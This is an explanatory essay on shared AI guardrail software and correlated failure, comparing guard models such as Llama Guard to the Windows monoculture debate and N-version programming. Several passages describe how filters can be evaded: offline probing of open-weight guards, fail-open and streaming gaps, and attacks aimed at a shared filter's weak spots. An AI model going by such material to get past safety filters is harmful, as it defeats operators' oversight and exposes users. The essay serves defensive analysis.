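# Shared AI guardrails: correlated weaknesses and attacks on safety software

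## What AI guardrails are and what they can share

An AI guardrail is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a database) is about to take. When it finds something the operator doesn't allow, it can block that input, output or action. Models also have safety training, which leads them to refuse many requests themselves. A guardrail is a further safeguard that the operator can add, change or remove without changing the model.

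Many operators don't write their own guardrails. They download a free filter, install a code library, or switch on a feature in a service they already rent, so a bank's chatbot and a homework app can end up with the same filter and the same weaknesses. Security researchers call this a monoculture, a population of systems that depend on the same component and so share its flaws. One worry is correlated failure, meaning failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Another is that attackers can attack the guardrail itself, since it is software and often has access to keys and private text.

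### One request, step by step

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, has documented its guardrails in enough detail that a reader can trace a request through them. Cloudflare announced the feature in a short product notice, *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025), and Liao explained how it works in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*.

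The user's prompt goes from the application to an AI gateway, a service that routes requests to AI models, holds access keys and often runs the guardrails. The gateway reads the whole request and needs a key to the model provider's account because it calls the model on the customer's behalf. According to Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes*, Cloudflare's customers can store those keys on the gateway, and Cloudflare began requiring callers to authenticate on every new gateway only in November 2026. Older gateways may continue without authentication.

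The gateway then checks the input by sending the prompt to Llama Guard 3 8B, a filter that Meta trained and Cloudflare runs on its own machines. In Liao's example, a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data undetected. Llama Guard returns "safe: false" for category S2, non-violent crimes. The customer has set that category to "block", so the gateway returns an error, OpenAI never receives the prompt, and nobody pays for an answer. If the customer had chosen "flag", the prompt would have gone through with a note in the log. Llama Guard needs very little access for this job because it just reads text and returns a verdict, and the gateway does the blocking.

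If Llama Guard doesn't respond, the same setting determines what happens to the request, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, a documentation page last updated in August 2026. If any category is set to "block", the gateway fails closed and lets nothing through. Otherwise, a category set to "flag" makes it fail open, and the request proceeds unchecked.

A prompt that passes the guardrail goes to the model, which may still refuse it. If the model is part of an agent, it can output a request to use a tool, which the application carries out with whatever permissions it has.

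The answer returns through the gateway, where Llama Guard checks it too. Llama Guard is designed to assess a complete answer, but many applications stream answers to the user word by word. One of Cloudflare's two interfaces holds the answer back until the check is done. The other streams the full answer to the user and only logs the verdict.

Finally, the gateway records prompts, responses and verdicts in a log and links them with an ID, so anyone who can open the log can read what people typed.

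Other gateways give their filters much more information. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. According to its *Custom Guardrail*, a check written by the customer can receive text, images, the available tools, the model's proposed tool calls, and the identity of the user and team behind the request. The check can block or rewrite the text. Sometimes the filter belongs to another company. In the setup described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway sends the conversation and the model's answer to an outside service. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a vendor's integration guide, points out that these filters don't cover traffic that bypasses the gateway.

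### Guard models, frameworks and gateways

People use "guardrail" loosely for all of these parts, but it helps to distinguish them. Llama Guard is a guard model, meaning a model trained or instructed to classify text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. It is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and inspect them. An attacker can therefore test inputs on a private copy for as long as they like without the attempts appearing in anyone else's logs.

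A guardrail framework is a code library that connects checks such as guard models to an application. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a small example. Each guard model has its own input and output formats, and the library handles the conversion for all of them, according to Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail*. A developer can swap one guard model for another by changing a name.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway and LiteLLM are gateways, and a gateway can offer more than one guard model. The gateway from WSO2, a software company, offers IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NeMo Guard alongside checks hosted by Amazon and Microsoft. So two services can share a gateway but use different guard models, or share a guard model but use different gateways.

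### From text to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set out the method that many later guard models follow. The policy is ordinary text. In Llama Guard, it consists of six numbered categories, such as "Criminal Planning", each with a description of what belongs in it. Software puts the policy into the guard model's input, along with the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the AI's. The guard model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories.

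Behind that word is a score. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a raw value *z* for every token (roughly, every word) that could come next. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, give the usual way to turn the two values that matter into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The guardrail then blocks the text if this probability reaches a threshold *t*. For example, if the value for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the value for "safe", the probability is about 0.88. The guardrail blocks the text if the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, but lets it pass if the threshold is 0.9.

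Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also produces more false refusals, where the guardrail blocks legitimate requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured both effects on Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts, the guard caught 24% of a set of harmful requests that the protected model was willing to answer. It also wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts containing alarming words. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, it caught 68% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 11.2% of XSTest. The right balance depends on the product. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guard models itself, suggests favoring caution for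 clinical tools and child safety, and leniency for creative tools.

The same threshold can also flag different shares of ordinary chats in different collections. Karne applied thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection to a second, where they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. What counts as unsafe also depends on the policy. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) scored the largest version on several public test sets with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that drops when a guard misses harm or raises false alarms. On the Aegis set, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. On ToxicChat the order flipped, with 68.9 for strict and 82.8 for loose, because the people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

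Some guard models leave little room to adjust the threshold for flagging content. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and reports that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When held to a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing platform, claims that Qwen3Guard can't have a continuous threshold because it prints a label instead of a probability. That seems too strong, since Karne ran the model directly, read the probability of "unsafe" and adjusted the threshold freely. But customers can't do this if a hosted service gives them only the printed label.

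Two services that use the same guard model with different thresholds will handle borderline text differently, but both will let through text that the guard scores near zero.

### What two guardrails can have in common

Using the same guard model is the most obvious kind of sharing. There are at least six others, most of them harder to see from outside.

- The same weights, meaning the trained parameters themselves. Every Cloudflare customer who switches the feature on gets the same Llama Guard 3 8B, and many other products have adopted models from that family.
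- The same base model. Makers usually start from an existing language model: Llama 2 for the first Llama Guard, Gemma 2 for Google's ShieldGemma, Qwen3 for Qwen3Guard. NVIDIA's NeMo Guard has "llama-3.1" in its file name, so a buyer who picks it to get away from Meta's technology hasn't gone all that far.
- The same training data. Meta, Google and IBM each used a different base model, and all three drew on harmlessness data that Anthropic had published. Inan and colleagues built their 13,997 examples from it. The ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, put 14,000 of Anthropic's examples into a raw pool of 134,000, and Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, took prompts from it for their first 7,000 pairs. This is a looser tie than it sounds, because each company had people label the material afresh (Meta used in-house staff, IBM outside annotators). Ding and colleagues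 have a closer one: they trained on two public sets and adjusted their scores to agree with the labels already there. One of those sets was Aegis 2.0, which Ghosh and Varshney (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, built for other developers to use.
- The same policy categories. If neither of two guards has a category for some kind of harm, both are likely to miss it, however well their makers trained them. Category lists overlap a lot already. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a merger of nine safety datasets in which similar violations kept turning up under different names.
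- The same code library. A bug in the way a framework prepares text would affect every guard model behind it, including ones with nothing else in common.
- The same host. If the machines that run Llama Guard for Cloudflare go down, every customer fails closed or fails open at the same moment.
- The same design habit. LiteLLM and Cloudflare wrote their gateways separately, and in both there is a way to stream an answer so that the check records a problem without being able to stop it.

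Only identical weights come close to guaranteeing that two guards make identical mistakes. If two guards merely share an ancestor model, there is reason to suspect common failures, but confirming them requires running the same inputs through both. *TRACE* (2026) found differences among 18 guard models. Some, such as the ShieldGemma series, blocked far too much, while PolyGuard-8B kept its rates of both missed harm and false refusals on prompts under 10%.

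### Wrong decisions and compromised software

So far the danger has been that the guard model calls a harmful request safe, or a harmless one unsafe, and makes the same mistake wherever it runs. The software around it works as intended.

An attacker can also compromise the guardrail's software by targeting its code, keys or updates, and its verdicts may all still be correct. An accident at LiteLLM illustrates what such a compromise could expose, though it involved no attacker and no missed harmful prompt. In March 2026, LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that some guardrails written by customers had passed the full request back to the gateway, which then logged it without removing the access keys. Anyone with permission to view those logs could read the keys in plain text.

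Attackers can also get in through updates. Developers usually install frameworks and gateways from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for the Python language. If an attacker gets malicious code into a release there, every user who installs it lets the attacker in. This is a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through software or updates they trust. Developers can protect against a bad release with version pinning, which fixes the exact version of a dependency so that new releases don't install automatically. However, pinning also delays useful updates, including fixes for vulnerabilities recorded under a public identifier called a CVE number.

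Reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other. A second guard model may catch what the first misses, but it also adds more code, another supplier and perhaps another key that an attacker could steal.

Sharing across services lets an attacker study one filter and use the results against many of them, while sharing inside one service weakens its safeguard stack, the set of guardrails it uses together. Operators stack guardrails in the hope that one will catch what another misses. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, this helps only if the layers fail on different inputs. Most layers in the stack they studied had no training data in common, but all of them guarded the same model, and an input that makes the model fail may make several of its guards fail too. Karne found a similar tie between guards and the model's own refusals. On the wordings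 that the protected model answered most often, four guard models from different makers caught the requests it still refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as the ones it answered.

A service can have one of these problems without the other. A thousand companies might run the same stack of different guardrails, or one company might build a private filter and use it for every layer. Cloudflare's standard setup has both problems to some degree, since Llama Guard 3 8B screens the prompt and then the response for every customer who has turned on both checks.

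## The 2003 dispute over the Windows monoculture

Twenty years before Llama Guard, security researchers were arguing about what happens when most computers run the same software, Microsoft Windows, and share its flaws. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that a single attack could reach nearly all the world's computers because they ran the same operating system.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals, published the report. The seven authors said nobody had paid them to write it (Fitzgerald, 2003, *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing*), but *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism* (Bridis, 2003) reported that the association had funded it.

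### The argument of the report

Geer and his co-authors first asked which attacks could threaten a whole society. An attacker might hit something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, but those systems are in known places, and a country can pay to guard them. They worried more about cascades, in which each infected machine goes on to attack others. Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), had recently spread through Windows computers this way. The worms spread quickly because attacking the next computer took almost no guesswork.

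A spare computer protects against random faults, as a hospital's spare generator does, but it doesn't help much against an attack that exploits a flaw both computers share. "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" concluded that the only real protection was to use several kinds of system, as a farmer grows more than one crop.

Most personal computers ran Windows in 2003. "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97%. The paper attributed this dominance to lock-in. Microsoft had tied its applications to its operating system through undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so competitors couldn't easily build replacements. Customers who wanted to leave still needed Microsoft Office, because everyone they exchanged files with used it.

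They also argued that Windows was unusually full of flaws. Starting from estimates that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones, they assumed that complexity grows with the square of code volume and concluded that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That assumption is a rule of thumb, and nobody had counted the flaws. The monoculture argument doesn't depend on Windows being unusually flawed, since an operating system with far fewer flaws, running on 94% of computers, would still expose all of them to whatever flaws remained. Their point about patches has better support. Slammer spread through a hole that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because so many users hadn't installed the fix.

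The main remedy was a 50% cap on any operating system's share of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The authors also wanted regulators to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on Linux and the Mac. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would just create two monopolies. They claimed that the cap would remove the monoculture risk, which seems optimistic, since an attack that disabled half of a country's hospital computers would still be a disaster.

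### Geer's dismissal

Dan Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy whose clients included Microsoft. The day after the report came out, @stake announced that he no longer worked there. The company told Bridis that it hadn't approved his part in the report and didn't share the views in it.

*More on Dan Geer* (Stormwalker, 2003), a mailing-list post, preserves two further explanations from @stake that appeared in Computerworld. Chris Wysopal, the director of research, accepted the premise that diversity lowers risk but thought the report was one-sided. An unnamed official said that a corporate officer should have shown more respect for a client, and that the content wasn't the issue.

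@stake gave Tuesday, the day before publication, as Geer's last day, but Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that he had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee on Wednesday morning. Microsoft denied any involvement, though its spokesman told Fitzgerald that @stake had called late on Tuesday to express disappointment in the report. @stake's spokeswoman said she knew nothing about the call. Geer thought Microsoft's role would be "forever impossible to ascertain" and suggested that a powerful customer doesn't need to ask. None of these accounts shows that Microsoft asked for his dismissal.

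Geer also told Fisher that he had asked nine academics to sign the report and that all had refused because they feared for their funding. One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, said he had other reasons, but was appalled by the firing. If Geer was right about the rest, a dominant supplier can also make independent criticism of its product harder to find.

### A thousand services and one filter

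A made-up example shows the effect of sharing a filter separately from the filter's quality. Suppose a thousand AI services each have a 1% chance of failing against a new attack. If each has its own filter and the filters fail independently, an average of ten services fail per attack. If they all use the same filter, the average is still ten, but either all thousand fail or none do.

| | Independent filters | One shared filter |
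|---|---|---|
| Average failures per new attack | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no service fails | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that every service fails | practically zero | 1% |
| Services broken by an attack built to beat one particular filter | about 11 | 1,000 |

Nearly every attack breaks between 4 and 16 services when their filters are independent, whereas with the shared filter, 99 attacks in 100 break none and the other breaks all of them. Real filters from different makers will usually fall between these extremes, and in 2026 researchers measured how far apart some AI safeguards are. A shared failure can also happen without an attacker, as it did in July 2024 when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers.

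An individual operator might not care, since its own risk is 1% either way. The difference matters to customers who would otherwise switch to a service that still works, and to the people who have to repair everything at once. *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management* (2011) includes the repair problem in a mathematical model of a company's network. In the model, shared flaws bring down several machines together, so repairs queue up and downtime grows. A company that considers only the convenience of compatibility will therefore buy too much of the same software.

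The last row of the table shows how a determined attacker changes the result. The 1% figure describes a single new attack, but an attacker who fails can try another. Beating a particular filter takes a hundred attempts on average. If all thousand services share that filter, the successful attack works on all of them. If the filters are independent, it works on the chosen service and, by chance, about ten of the other 999. Shared and independent filters therefore have the same average only if attackers don't keep trying after they fail.

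Attackers can also choose which filter to study. A column in Communications of the ACM, *Risks of Monoculture*, points out that diseases find their victims at random, while people who attack computers pick their targets, and a monoculture offers them a bigger reward. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to estimate when criminals would start to bother with Apple's Macs. A Forbes article from 2012, which MacSurfer carried, gives the calculation. Let *f* be the share of computers that aren't Macs and *v* the value of infecting one computer. O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stops 80% of new attacks on the other computers, and that Macs have none. The two targets are then equally attractive when

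$$(1 - 0.8)\,f\,v = (1 - f)\,v$$

which gives *f* = 5/6. Macs should become the better target once they pass about 17% of the market.

It happened sooner, when Macs had a share of only about 11%. The Flashback trojan infected around 700,000 of them in April 2012, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). In the Forbes article, a newer antivirus detection rate of 93% lowered the equation's threshold to 6.5%. This is somewhat weak support for the model, because the new rate was used only after the outbreak. O'Donnell also admitted that he had left out the effort of learning to attack a new system and had treated every computer as equally valuable.

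Still, the basic trade-off carries over to the thousand services. An unusual product protects its users only if it is also reasonably good. Suppose 900 of the services use a popular filter that stops 99% of new attacks, and 100 use an obscure one that stops 90%. An attempt against the popular filter then breaks nine services on average, while an attempt against the obscure one breaks ten, so the attacker should target the obscure one.

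### The objections

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, objected that the alternatives to Windows had security flaws too. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, he noted that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from CERT, an organisation that tracks security problems, involved Linux or other open-source products. Geer didn't disagree, and told the same outlet that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad". His argument was about everyone having the same flaws and doesn't depend on Windows having more of them. Gartenberg's stronger objection was that a business running two systems must deal with the security problems of both.

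In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to Geer that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their computers. He wrote that an airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

After the Slammer worm disrupted its operations in 2003, Continental Airlines considered moving away from a single platform. Its security director told eWeek (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006) that the decision "came down to economics", because each extra system would have needed its own specialists.

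That is a good reason for Continental to stay with Windows, but it doesn't show that everyone is better off when every company does the same. *Risks of Monoculture* describes a tragedy of the commons in which each buyer gains from standardising, although the internet as a whole would gain from more variety. For much the same reason, Geer and his co-authors wanted governments to step in. eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* reported that Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, called that "forced diversity" in a 2004 debate with Geer.

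Other critics doubted that the monoculture existed. Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned what counts as "essentially the same software" and what "cascading failures" means. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that the Storm worm had infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and settings. Services that share a guard model also differ in their settings, but as the threshold example showed, a different threshold won't catch text that the guard scores near zero.

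Schneier concluded that two systems are little better than one. Cowan (2003) had made a similar point a month before the Geer report, in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*. He argued that an intelligent attacker can beat two different systems with about twice the effort, and that the defender also pays about twice as much to run them. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". He calculated that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but said it would struggle to find more than three such systems.

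Charney went further and reasoned that the world would need millions of different operating systems, because Slammer had measurably slowed the internet after infecting a tiny fraction of 1% of its machines. The argument works for worms, which flood the network with traffic, but it has less force for AI filters, because a filter that misses a harmful prompt doesn't start attacking other systems.

### When diversity pays

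Schneier's most serious objection was that a diverse network can be less secure, since an attacker who needs only one way in can pick the weakest system. Geer and his co-authors had argued nearly the opposite, that diversity lets part of the network survive. Both can be right, depending on how well the machines are separated. If breaking into one gives access to all the others, the network is only as secure as its weakest machine. Proper separation lets the machines that survive an attack keep working.

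Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Schneier), computer scientists at Cornell, worked this out in more detail for the US Air Force. The Air Force was about to give its staff nearly identical desktop computers, and in October 2007 a workshop with 18 speakers considered whether this was a mistake. Schneider (2008) reported in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* that the answer depends on the type of attack.

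- Configuration attacks exploit bad settings. A monoculture helps, because experts can prepare one careful setup for everyone, whereas in a diverse network somebody will almost certainly get something wrong.
- Technology attacks exploit mistakes in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, for the reasons Geer gave.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that others place in it. Diversity makes these worse, because it offers the attacker more kinds of machine to start from.

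The workshop recommended going ahead with the identical desktops, then adding automatic variation to the software and reducing how much the machines trusted one another. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued that combining a monoculture with automatic variation was a sensible defence. Their case for starting with a monoculture rests on the belief that configuration mistakes were the main problem at the time, which the workshop had no data to check. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easy configuration mistakes were gone.

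### Variation inside a single product

The automatic variation that Birman and Schneider had in mind goes back to Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley's *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). They asked whether copies of one program could differ in ways that attackers would notice but users would not. Their test case was the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program accepts more input than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Attackers can use this to take over the program, but they usually need to know how its memory is arranged.

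Forrest and her colleagues modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, to add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to larger blocks of memory. A Linux printing program compiled this way worked as before, but a known attack on it failed. The padding increased use of the affected memory by 10–15% and barely affected speed. They tested the method against only one attack and noted that it left part of the memory predictable.

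Microsoft included a version of this idea, address space layout randomisation, in Windows Vista. When a Vista computer starts, it loads system code into any of 256 possible locations, so an attacker has a 1-in-256 chance of guessing the right address, according to *Microsoft Finds (Random) Way to Secure Vista* (Naraine, 2006). An attack that relied on one fixed address would succeed on about 3,900 out of a million vulnerable machines. Microsoft's *Alleged Bugs in Windows Vista's ASLR Implementation* acknowledges that some other systems randomise more than this. Still, 256 variants is far more than the three Bradner thought possible, and the customer has only one operating system to look after. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication".

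The protection is limited, though. A wrong guess often crashes the program, as Schneider warned, so an attacker who can't take over a service may still be able to knock it offline. Attackers can also get around the protection by persuading people to run malicious software themselves, as Flashback did by posing as an Adobe update. *Musings* concluded in 2012 that Vista-era defences like this one had done little to curb the large volume of Windows malware.

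Guard models pose a more basic problem for randomisation, which works when an attack depends on a detail that can change without affecting what the program does. Someone who gets a harmful prompt past a guard model exploits how it judges text, so two copies of Llama Guard with different memory layouts would still give the same wrong verdict.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

The 50% cap would not have protected against the two most famous shared flaws of the following decades. Both were in open-source libraries, which developers build into products that run on many operating systems.

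Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. It became public in 2014 and could let attackers retrieve a site's private keys and impersonate the site. Netcraft (2014) found the affected feature switched on at 17.5% of the encrypted sites it surveyed, accounting for about half a million security certificates. Geer applied his old argument to the flaw in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*. He called it a common-mode failure, meaning a single fault that affects many systems at once, though he didn't think OpenSSL was widespread enough to be an internet-scale monoculture. Although the fix was easy to write, deploying it was slow because the faulty code was in so many places. Geer still preferred open-source code for important systems, since people can at least learn from its failures, but he admitted that openness hadn't prevented this one.

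Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs use to keep logs. Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than experts expected, Cybersecurity Dive reported, even though it had looked like the catastrophe that Geer and his co-authors predicted. Much of the damage was the work it created. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Log4j was also hard to find inside other products, and the board expected unpatched copies to stay in use for at least another decade, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

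## The 1986 multiversion experiment and the arithmetic of joint failure

Bradner's calculation for ten unrelated operating systems assumed that no two of them shared a flaw. Software engineers had been making a similar assumption since the 1970s, and operators who stack guardrails also rely on it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it in the 1980s.

### N-version programming

A spare copy of a program has the same bugs as the original, so Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer. A three-version system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, each pair fails together on one input in a million. There are three pairs, so the system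 fails on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that engineers were already relying on this idea. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Some enthusiasts thought that voting would make careful development unnecessary, and that buyers could get their versions by mail order from hobbyists.

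### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson recruited 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote their own version of the same Pascal program, which was part of a simulated anti-missile system. The program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions (such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It produced 241 true-or-false results for each input, and any wrong result counted as a failure.

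The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same bugs from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million inputs were equivalent to about twenty years of use.

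Six of the 27 versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students probably made the same mistakes independently, since the shared faults turned up at both universities, 3,000 miles apart. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, checked for only one of the two possible angles. One version with this mistake failed 231 times and another 37 times, and every input that broke the second also broke the first. The student with the most real-time programming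 experience, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as other students.

### The defenders of N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis, at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis mainly objected that the students had followed a "casual programming process" instead of the rigorous method that UCLA had developed. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his own published definition, and that the students' programs were more reliable than UCLA's. The students' average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. In an earlier experiment at UCLA, whose programmers were also students, the figure was 27%, although Knight and Leveson admitted that the UCLA inputs may have been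 unusually hard.

The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment with six versions in six languages. The researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, but they hadn't tested whether the versions failed on the same inputs. A count of identical faults can miss joint failures. In Knight and Leveson's programs, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the code. Two AI filters could likewise miss the same request for different reasons, and comparing their designs wouldn't reveal it.

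Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu thought the task was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was only 6 pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was long because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ.

Mark Joseph, another of the former students, objected to the definition of failure. If two of three versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement and give no answer. Knight and Leveson said that giving no answer is also a failure, since otherwise a program that always stopped would be perfectly reliable. Whether giving no answer is acceptable depends on the system. A railway can turn its signals red, and an AI gateway can fail closed, but an aircraft in flight needs its controls to keep working.

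The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. It tested 20 programs developed at four universities with a method close to UCLA's newer one, and also found that the failures weren't independent. Still, all of these programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson said in their original paper that the result might not extend to other applications.

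Voting still helped a lot in their experiment. The average three-version system failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than the average single version. If the same programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.0001%, roughly forty times lower. Reliability also varied widely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) pointed out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

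### Two checks on the same input

Suppose that two checks examine the same input and fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the probability that both checks would fail if their failures were independent. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between two lists, one for each check, with a 1 for every input on which that check fails and a 0 for every other input. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation.

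If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, the square root is 0.09. With ρ = 0, both miss 1% of the requests. With ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. With ρ = 1, they miss the same 10%, so the second filter catches nothing that the first one misses. When two filters are equally good, adding the second gives 1 − ρ times the benefit it would give if their failures were independent, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit.

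Correlation increases joint failure by a larger factor when failures are rare. If two checks each fail once in a thousand inputs, even ρ = 0.1 raises the rate of joint failure from one in a million to about one in ten thousand.

The formula applies directly when either filter can block a request on its own. Nuclear plants can use the same arrangement, with two programs that can each order a shutdown. Majority voting needs a longer calculation, which also depends on how often versions fail together.

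### Hard inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that ρ can be above zero even when the programmers don't communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification, and let θ(*x*) be the fraction of them that would fail on input *x*. Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from this collection, so the probability that both fail on that particular input is θ(*x*)². At this stage the failures are still independent. To get the overall probability of joint failure, average over all the inputs that users might send. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

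$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

*E*[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so its square is the chance that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

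For example, suppose each version fails half the time on the same tenth of the inputs, and 1% of the time on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%. Independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.059², about 0.35%. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01², about 2.5%, which is about seven times as high. The earlier formula gives a ρ of 0.39, although neither team influenced the other.

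The first version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. It raises the probability of a hard input from 10% to 85%, and therefore raises the probability that the second version also fails from 5.9% to about 43%.

These figures assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. An attacker who learned to recognise the hard tenth would get past both versions 25% of the time. Filters that seem to fail on different inputs in ordinary traffic may therefore give much less protection against someone looking for their shared weak spots.

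Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how uneven difficulty affects voting. In one hypothetical example, no input caused more than 10% of the possible programs to fail, and the average program failed on two inputs in ten thousand. A vote among five versions reduced failures by a factor of about a hundred, but if the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than a hundred thousand. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, when five would have been enough under independence. If more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

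They doubted that a single correlation number could describe all this, since the chance of failing together varies from input to input. A value of ρ measured on one set of prompts may be badly wrong for another. For the most critical software, measurement may be impossible. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs.

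### Deliberately different methods

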